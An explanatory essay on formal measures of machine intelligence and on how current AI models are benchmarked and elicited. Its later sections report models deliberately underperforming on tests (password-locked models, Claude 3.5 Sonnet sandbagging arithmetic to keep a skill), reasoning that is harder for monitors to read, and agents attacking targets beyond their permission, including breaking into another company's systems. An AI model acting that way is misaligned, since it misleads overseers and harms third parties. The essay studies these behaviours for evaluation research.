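The claim fails for evaders that react to guesses. If p and p⁺ ever guess differently after the same digits, an evader can play those digits and tell from the next guess which predictor it is facing. It can then let p win every later round while always contradicting p⁺. For any two predictors that behave differently, each can therefore learn some evader that the other cannot. No predictor is better than another in every respect, so a ranking needs a coarser comparison.

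### Hibbard's levels

Hibbard groups evaders by how long they take to choose. Let t(n) be the most steps an evader can need to choose its digit after n rounds. A function f outgrows t if f(n) is greater than t(n) for every n beyond some point. Hibbard defines a sequence of functions f₁, f₂, f₃, …, each at least as large as the one before. They come from a standard list of the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those a program can compute if the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts.

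An evader belongs to level m if fₘ outgrows its running time. A predictor's score is the largest m for which it learns every evader in level m. The score is 0 if no level meets this condition and infinite if every level does.

A predictor that always answers quickly cannot score very high. An evader can simulate it almost as quickly, so some evader at a fairly low level will defeat it. A high score requires a predictor that will spend a very long time on a single digit.

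One method can reach any level. Each round, the predictor adds one more program from a list of all possible programs and runs each program it has added for a limited number of steps. It discards the programs that contradict the evader's digits so far, and guesses what the first remaining program would play next. Suppose the evader is the 50th program on the list. Once the predictor is considering all of the first 50, each of the 49 before the evader can cause at most one mistake, because the predictor discards a program after it leads to a wrong guess. If the time limit is long enough for the evader's level, the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

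With a generous enough time limit, the same method can score infinity, the highest possible score. Some computable functions, such as the Ackermann function, outgrow every primitive recursive function, and a predictor that uses one of them as its time limit learns every evader in every level. Alexander and Hibbard acknowledge that all sufficiently intelligent predictors tie at infinity, and that below infinity, one extra point indicates little about how much harder the evaders are. Another problem is that a short search program with no other skill can get the highest score, because the game doesn't limit the predictor's computing time.

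No procedure can compute the score for every predictor. The proof again relies on Turing's result about the halting problem. A predictor that always guesses 1 never learns the constant evader, so it has some finite score m. For any program T, we can build a predictor that guesses 1 while T is running and switches to the search method for level m + 1 if T stops. This predictor scores more than m if T stops and exactly m if it doesn't. Anyone who could always tell which of two predictors scores higher could therefore determine whether T stops.

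A practical test would have to end after a finite number of rounds, but the definition gives no weight to any finite number of them. A predictor could lose the first million rounds and then learn to predict the evader, or win them all and then start losing.

### Ranking agents by the ordinals they know

Replacing Hibbard's levels with a finer scale of real numbers would not solve the problem of ties. Alexander and Hibbard prove that no scale of real numbers can both give faster-growing functions higher values and have no upper limit. On such a scale, some function would score above 1, another above 2, another above 3 and so on. But there is always a function that outgrows all of these, and its score would have to exceed every whole number, which no real number does.

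Ordinals can go further. They are positions in a line that continues after the counting numbers run out. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω² and far beyond. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, introduces ordinals with small programs that print other programs:

- The program "End" prints nothing and stands for 0.
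- A program that prints "End" stands for 1, and a program that prints that one stands for 2.
- A program that prints all of these in turn, forever, stands for ω.
- A program that prints only the program for ω stands for ω + 1.

A program counts as a notation for an ordinal only if everything it prints is also one. It then stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints. No program can print exactly the full set of notations, so there are always more for an agent to find. Alexander argues that naming much larger ordinals takes creativity and an ability to generalise, because the agent must notice the pattern in its earlier methods and devise a method that goes beyond it.

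In Alexander's test, testers order a group of agents to do nothing except state what they know to be true, in a formal language that can describe ordinals and what each agent would state. The testers then immediately cut off the agents' senses. An agent's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than all those for which it recognises a notation. An agent that recognises notations only for the finite numbers has rank ω.

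The central theorem is that if agent A knows agent B's code, and knows that everything B states is true, then A ranks above B. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, gives a less technical version of the proof:

1. A writes a program P that simulates B and prints every ordinal notation B would ever state.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints is a genuine notation. P is therefore a genuine notation too, and A knows it.
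3. P stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those B recognises, which is B's rank. A recognises P, so A's rank is higher.

For example, if B had rank ω, P would stand for ω and A would have rank at least ω + 1. A only has to write P and reason about it, so the proof works even if P would take too long to run.

### Does the theorem rule out an intelligence explosion?

In an intelligence explosion, machines would design more intelligent machines, which would design still more intelligent ones, and so on. In the 2019 paper, Alexander argues that the theorem is evidence against this. A machine that designs another would presumably know the new machine's code and make sure that it believed no mathematical falsehoods. The new machine would then rank below its designer. The chain would also have to end, because ordinals cannot decrease forever. For instance, the first step down from ω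 leads to a finite number. If that number is 1,000, at most 1,000 more steps are possible.

The inference is much weaker than the theorem, because a machine's rank reflects everything it would state if it had forever to think. A designer's rank therefore includes credit for whatever its creation would eventually work out. Deep Blue's engineers had its code and could in principle have calculated its moves by hand, but that would not have helped them beat it in a real game. A designer might still rank higher than a new machine that could do in a day what would take the designer 1,000 years. In 2020 Alexander accepted that descendants might be faster and better at solving problems even as their ranks fell. Most people who worry about an explosion have those practical abilities in mind.

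Even a chain that must end can be very long. A machine of rank ω could produce one of rank 1,000,000, followed by 999,999 more generations, each one rank lower than the last. If each generation were twice as fast as the one before, a hundred generations would bring an enormous change.

A designer may also lack the knowledge that the theorem requires. Developers have a complete copy of any neural network they train, but they can't prove that all its mathematical beliefs are true. If a machine trained its successor the same way, the theorem would not apply, and the successor could have a higher rank.

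Alexander points out another gap in the theorem. Two designers could each write half of a machine and keep their half secret from the other. Neither would know the full code, so the machine could outrank both. This gap may close if a single earlier machine created both designers and could infer what they would build. A machine could also outrank its designer by learning from the world after its creation. Alexander replies that testers could tell the designer everything the new machine had observed before comparing the two. The theorem would then hold, but real designers would often not have those observations.

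### What a narrow score leaves out

If a commanded predictor does well, the underlying agent can do at least that well at the task. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the agent may lack the skill, misunderstand the order or deliberately play badly. Researchers now test real models for deliberate underperformance. Alexander imagines some agents in the ordinal test falling silent, or stating that 1 = 0 out of anger at being cut off from their senses, and concludes that we can say little about such agents. The measure therefore works only for agents known to be obedient, although testers have more reason to worry about agents that may disobey.

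The score also depends on when the agent receives its order. If an agent spends Monday reading about the evaders it will face, it might do much better if testers give the order on Tuesday than on Sunday, even though they block the same inputs each time. The filter keeps out new information, except what the agent can infer from the digits, but it doesn't erase what the agent already knows. Alexander and Hibbard therefore refer to the predictor that an agent generates at a particular time.

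A prediction test can fail to detect high skill in other areas. Alexander and Hibbard accept that an agent might be very intelligent in many ways and still predict sequences badly, or the reverse. Alexander's ordinal test has a similar weakness, since some very intelligent people don't know what an ordinal is. Alexander suggests adding a definition to the order given to the agent.

### AIXI as a predictor

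A mathematical guarantee for a pure predictor may not hold for an agent that does the same task. The clearest example is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter state that AIXI has the highest possible score on their measure of intelligence.

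*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) examines how AIXI guesses the digits of a binary sequence when it receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. An agent that knows the probabilities behind the sequence makes the same guesses as the best possible predictor. AIXI has to learn those probabilities. It considers every computable explanation, as Solomonoff induction does, but the proofs for the two differ.

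For a fixed sequence of complexity K, Solomonoff induction makes a number of errors at most proportional to K. Hutter could prove only a limit of about 2ᴷ errors for AIXI. If K is 20 bits, the first limit is a small multiple of 20 and the second is around a million, ignoring constant factors.

The gap arises because AIXI does not start with the assumption that its task is only to predict. A pure predictor gets the same evidence from a wrong guess of 1 as from a right guess of 0, since both reveal that the digit was 0. AIXI cannot treat the two as equivalent, because it also considers environments in which its guess affects what happens. Each error by the pure predictor eliminates about half of the remaining possibilities, by weight. Hutter's proof for AIXI guarantees only that each error eliminates at least one program, and up to about 2ᴷ programs are short enough to mislead it.

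AIXI may well predict much better than Hutter could prove. He suspects that its errors are also at most proportional to K, and he could not construct a sequence on which it does worse. But even the weak limit applies only to a version of AIXI that tries to maximise its next reward. Hutter leaves the version that plans further ahead as an open problem. That version might give an answer it expects to be wrong to find out whether its answers change the later digits.

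### Intelligence relative to a task

Some researchers doubt that a score can describe an agent apart from its context. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context. They imagine three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto is looking for a museum in Manhattan and eventually gets there, because even random turns work on a regular street grid. Notto carries a notebook of directions and finds his way far more reliably. Wotto is hiking in the woods, has lost his phone and can't get back to his car. Their ability to navigate depends on where they are and what they carry. Barack and Jaegle conclude that no single scale can compare the intelligence of agents in different contexts.

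On this view, blocking an agent's inputs changes what testers are measuring. The score applies to the agent with its filter, not to the same agent with a web browser, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from one test. Testers can still learn something about the agent, though. Barack and Jaegle note that without his illness, Wotto could learn to find his way by bent twigs or the angle of the sun. A healthy hiker in the same woods therefore has an ability that Wotto lacks. Testers can find such differences by comparing agents in one context and then changing the context.

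Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reaches a related conclusion mathematically. In Majumdar's framework, calling an agent generally intelligent means nothing until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them and what resources the agent may use. Suppose an agent must fail no more than 5% of the time to count as general, and it currently fails 2% of the time. If a task that it always fails replaces 4% of the mix, its failure rate becomes

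0.96 × 2% + 4% ≈ 5.9%,

and it no longer qualifies, although nothing about the agent has changed.

Arbitrarily small changes in the mix can have this effect, as Majumdar writes, but only on an agent already close to the limit. If the difficult task replaced 3% of the mix, the agent above would fail 4.9% of the time and still qualify. Majumdar also proves that an agent's lowest average score over all possible mixes equals its score on its worst task. An agent that had to do well under every mix would therefore have to do well at every task.

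Legg and Hutter's measure can survive this criticism, because their weights specify a particular mix of environments. People still disagree about whether simplicity gives that mix a special status. A guessing game puts all the weight on a single kind of task. Testers who want to know what an agent could do with a web browser and a budget would have to test it on tasks that use both.

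## Measuring today's models on restricted tasks

Formal measures of intelligence are impossible to compute or assume unlimited time, so developers give current models many separate tests. Each test limits the model to certain tasks, tools and forms of answer, and a model's scores can differ widely between tests. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on a very hard mathematics test and 20.8% on a collection of paid freelance projects.

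### GPT-6 Astra on two tests

The mathematics test is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. The 97.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is for a revised version of the tier. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that AI systems have now solved every problem in the tier at least once, and that Epoch considers it saturated, or too easy to separate the best models. The test restricts the subject to mathematics and the answer to something a program can check, but it leaves the model fairly free in how it works. In an earlier round, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, models could search the web and run code.

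The freelance test is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web apps, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 240 projects worth $144,000, or $600 each on average. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

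These percentages depend on how hard the tasks are, so they don't mean that Astra is nearly five times as good at mathematics as at freelance work. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. They asked five AI systems to settle them with proofs in Lean, on a budget of $300 a problem. Four of the systems settled none. Astra settled two, a score of 3%, compared with 97.6% on the other mathematics tasks.

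Partial success also counts differently in the two tests. A FrontierMath problem has one final answer, but a freelance project may have many parts that a client would check. Suppose a project has 20 parts, and an agent gets each one right 92.5% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete 0.925²⁰, or 21%, of such projects. If it got each part right 95.6% of the time, it would complete 41%. A small improvement in reliability could therefore nearly double the score, and an agent that fails most projects may still get most of their parts right.

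### TasteVal: designing experiments without running them

Most tests mix several skills, so a model might fail a research task because it chose a poor experiment or because it wrote faulty code. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, restrict the model on purpose to separate the two. They measure how well it designs experiments and draws conclusions, and they give all the programming to another agent:

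1. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words.
2. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor (GPU) and reports the results.
3. The Researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment. This continues until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed.

The eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The Researcher gets scores for its attempts on one set of data, but its final score comes from another set that it never sees. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can be trained on them.

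Twenty-four human experts worked with the same Coder and the same budgets. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their field beforehand and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison, which is harder for a model to beat than a typical expert's attempt.

The main result is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a given score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

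Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores from the same runs, ignoring how quickly each model reached them. By that measure, the models' results doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Recent models reach an expert's score much faster than earlier ones did, but their final results have improved more gradually.

Separating the skills could have handicapped the models, since the Researcher never sees the code. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do whole tasks alone. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, a difference well within the margin of error. The separation doesn't seem to have held Opus 4.8 back, but a model that programs much better than the Coder might lose more from it.

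The restriction also leaves out much of what researchers do. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't measure whether a model can choose one worth solving. It also supplies a quick and reliable score, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had not attempted the harder version.

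The test also brought out little originality. An AI reviewer classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may have rewarded good combinations of known methods. The models were worse than the strongest experts at judging results. Those experts measured how much a score varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

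Tests of other parts of research judgment give mixed results. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models came close to the researchers in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. The two results seem to conflict, partly because the tests score different things. A brilliant proposal that no human researcher thought of would score badly in a comparison with published work.

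Jaffe and Sherburn also gave models the narrower task of only predicting how experiments would score. This skill helps in designing experiments because a researcher who can foresee a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.608 on their scale, and random variation made an error below about 0.211 impossible. Models have closed roughly half the gap between these two errors. Models that now match or beat experts at designing experiments are still far from the limit at predicting the results. Testers who told a model only to predict, as Alexander and Hibbard suggest, might therefore underrate its ability to design experiments.

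### Evidence for a general ability

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others. In 2023 David Ilić analysed public leaderboards covering more than 1,200 language models and found that a single factor accounted for about 85% of the variation in performance. This factor resembles the general factor psychologists find in human test scores.

Epoch uses the same regularity to place many tests on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model m a capability C and each test b a difficulty D, and fits them to the published scores with a formula of the form

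expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b (C_m − D_b))),

where a_b is how sharply scores on the test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. With an invented value of 0.2 for a_b, a model with a capability of 166 would score 97% on a test of difficulty 148 and 21% on a test of difficulty 172.5. Astra's two scores are therefore compatible with a single general ability, if freelance projects are simply harder.

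Scores on the index also correlate closely with results on TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the logarithm of each leading model's compute multiplier against its ECI score and fitted two straight lines, one for models before December 2025 and one for later models. These lines explained 95% of the variation, but two lines based only on release dates explained 96%. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so tests can correlate strongly even if they measure separate skills that developers happen to improve at the same time.

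Comparing models of similar age avoids much of this problem. If one number fully described a model's ability, a model that was ahead on one test would be ahead on every other, apart from chance. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were both available in September 2026, do not fit that pattern:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many subjects) | 57.2% | 65.0% |
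| Remote Labor Index | 20.8% | 17.9% |
| ECI, all tests | 166 | 164 |
| ECI, software engineering only | 164 | 167 |

The ECI figures come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which also reports a record score of 170 for Astra in mathematics. The overall gap of two points is small, given that Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for an older model, o1, is almost three points wide. On a rival index from Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines different tests, the two models are tied.

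The relation between general and narrow ability can also change over time. Before December 2025, the multiplier on TasteVal doubled with every 15.7 points on the ECI, so a ten-point gain went with a multiplier about 1.6 times as high. Since then it has doubled with every 4.6 points, so a ten-point gain goes with a multiplier about 4.5 times as high. Predictions based on the earlier trend would have badly underestimated how well later models design experiments.

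A high score on the index does not guarantee that a model can do a job well either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A narrow score is therefore useful for comparing a model with much weaker or stronger ones, but it is poor evidence of whether the model can do a particular job.

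### How testing conditions change a score

Elicitation is the effort to get a system to show its full ability on a test, and too little of it can make a capable model look weak. The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results with two scaffolds. With the standard scaffold, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The second scaffold also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the second. At a low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Better elicitation doesn't always cost more, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

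ARC Prize, which runs the test, will keep reporting both results because they measure different things. Results from the standard scaffold show how models compare under the same conditions, while the other result is closer to what Astra can do with the tools its developer built for it. The higher score is more useful for judging whether a model is dangerous.

In mathematics, getting a few more correct answers can be expensive. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, gave five systems ten questions and 24 hours. Astra alone answered seven correctly for $36, while ProofCouncil, a scaffold that also uses Astra, answered nine for $1,888. Simply running a model a second time can also help. On the original Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total.

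Changes in elicitation also make it harder to measure progress. The best agent completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index when the test appeared in 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models stronger scaffolds, so the increase reflects improvements in both.

### Models that hold back

A model could also fail a test deliberately. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied this in 2024 by training language models to answer as a weaker model would unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good answers, without the password, was often enough to fully recover the hidden ability. Training on one task could also unlock other hidden abilities, even some that had a different password.

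Testers may not have good answers to train on, especially for tasks that people can't do. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often worked in such cases, as long as testers could score the model's answers. But this method works only if the model succeeds occasionally.

These results are encouraging, but the models had no reason to resist. They had learned to answer badly, and more training replaced that habit. A model with its own goals might try to keep its ability hidden during the extra training too. There is some evidence that models can underperform for a reason. In late 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did worse at arithmetic after reading that high scores would lead its developers to remove the skill.

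The UK AI Security Institute later organised a contest in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The second team had little success identifying them from their behaviour. Fine-tuning restored the models' performance, in some cases with a single correct example. But it also improved some models that had not been underperforming, so a higher score after fine-tuning did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

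Testers can sometimes tell that a model is deliberately underperforming by reading its written reasoning, but this may become harder. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI also says that Astra still seems to have difficulty hiding the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

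### What success and failure establish

A success is strong evidence that a model has the tested ability, provided the test measures what its designers intended. It may not if a model can succeed by remembering material from its training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that models had seen old flaws during training, so it built another version from flaws at most three months old. Astra scored 39% on that version, and Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The recent flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

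FrontierMath raised a similar worry, because OpenAI funded it and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems and their solutions. Access does not seem to have helped GPT-5 Pro, which solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch had kept from OpenAI and only three of the other 28.

A failure is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the elicitation. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If it does, their method will bring the ability out 60% of the time, and if it doesn't, the model always fails. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

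(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

If five methods fail independently, the probability drops to about 1%. But if they all fail for the same reason, such as the model holding back, the probability stays at 29% because the four extra failures add no information.

Some failures don't reflect a lack of ability. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data instead of scoring them as zero. A model whose developers filtered a subject out of its training data may also fail a task on that subject but succeed once a user supplies the missing text.

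Success or failure on a restricted task doesn't show how a model will behave when it has more freedom. In OpenAI's security tests, for example, Astra was better than Sol at developing attacks, succeeding in 42.4% of tasks on a test called ExploitGym compared with Sol's 30.3%. OpenAI also gave both models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

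The behaviour test also has limits. OpenAI designed it after its agents broke into another company's systems in July, so the test covers a kind of misconduct the company already knew about. Astra might also behave differently if it recognised the test, or if it had tools and opportunities the test did not include.
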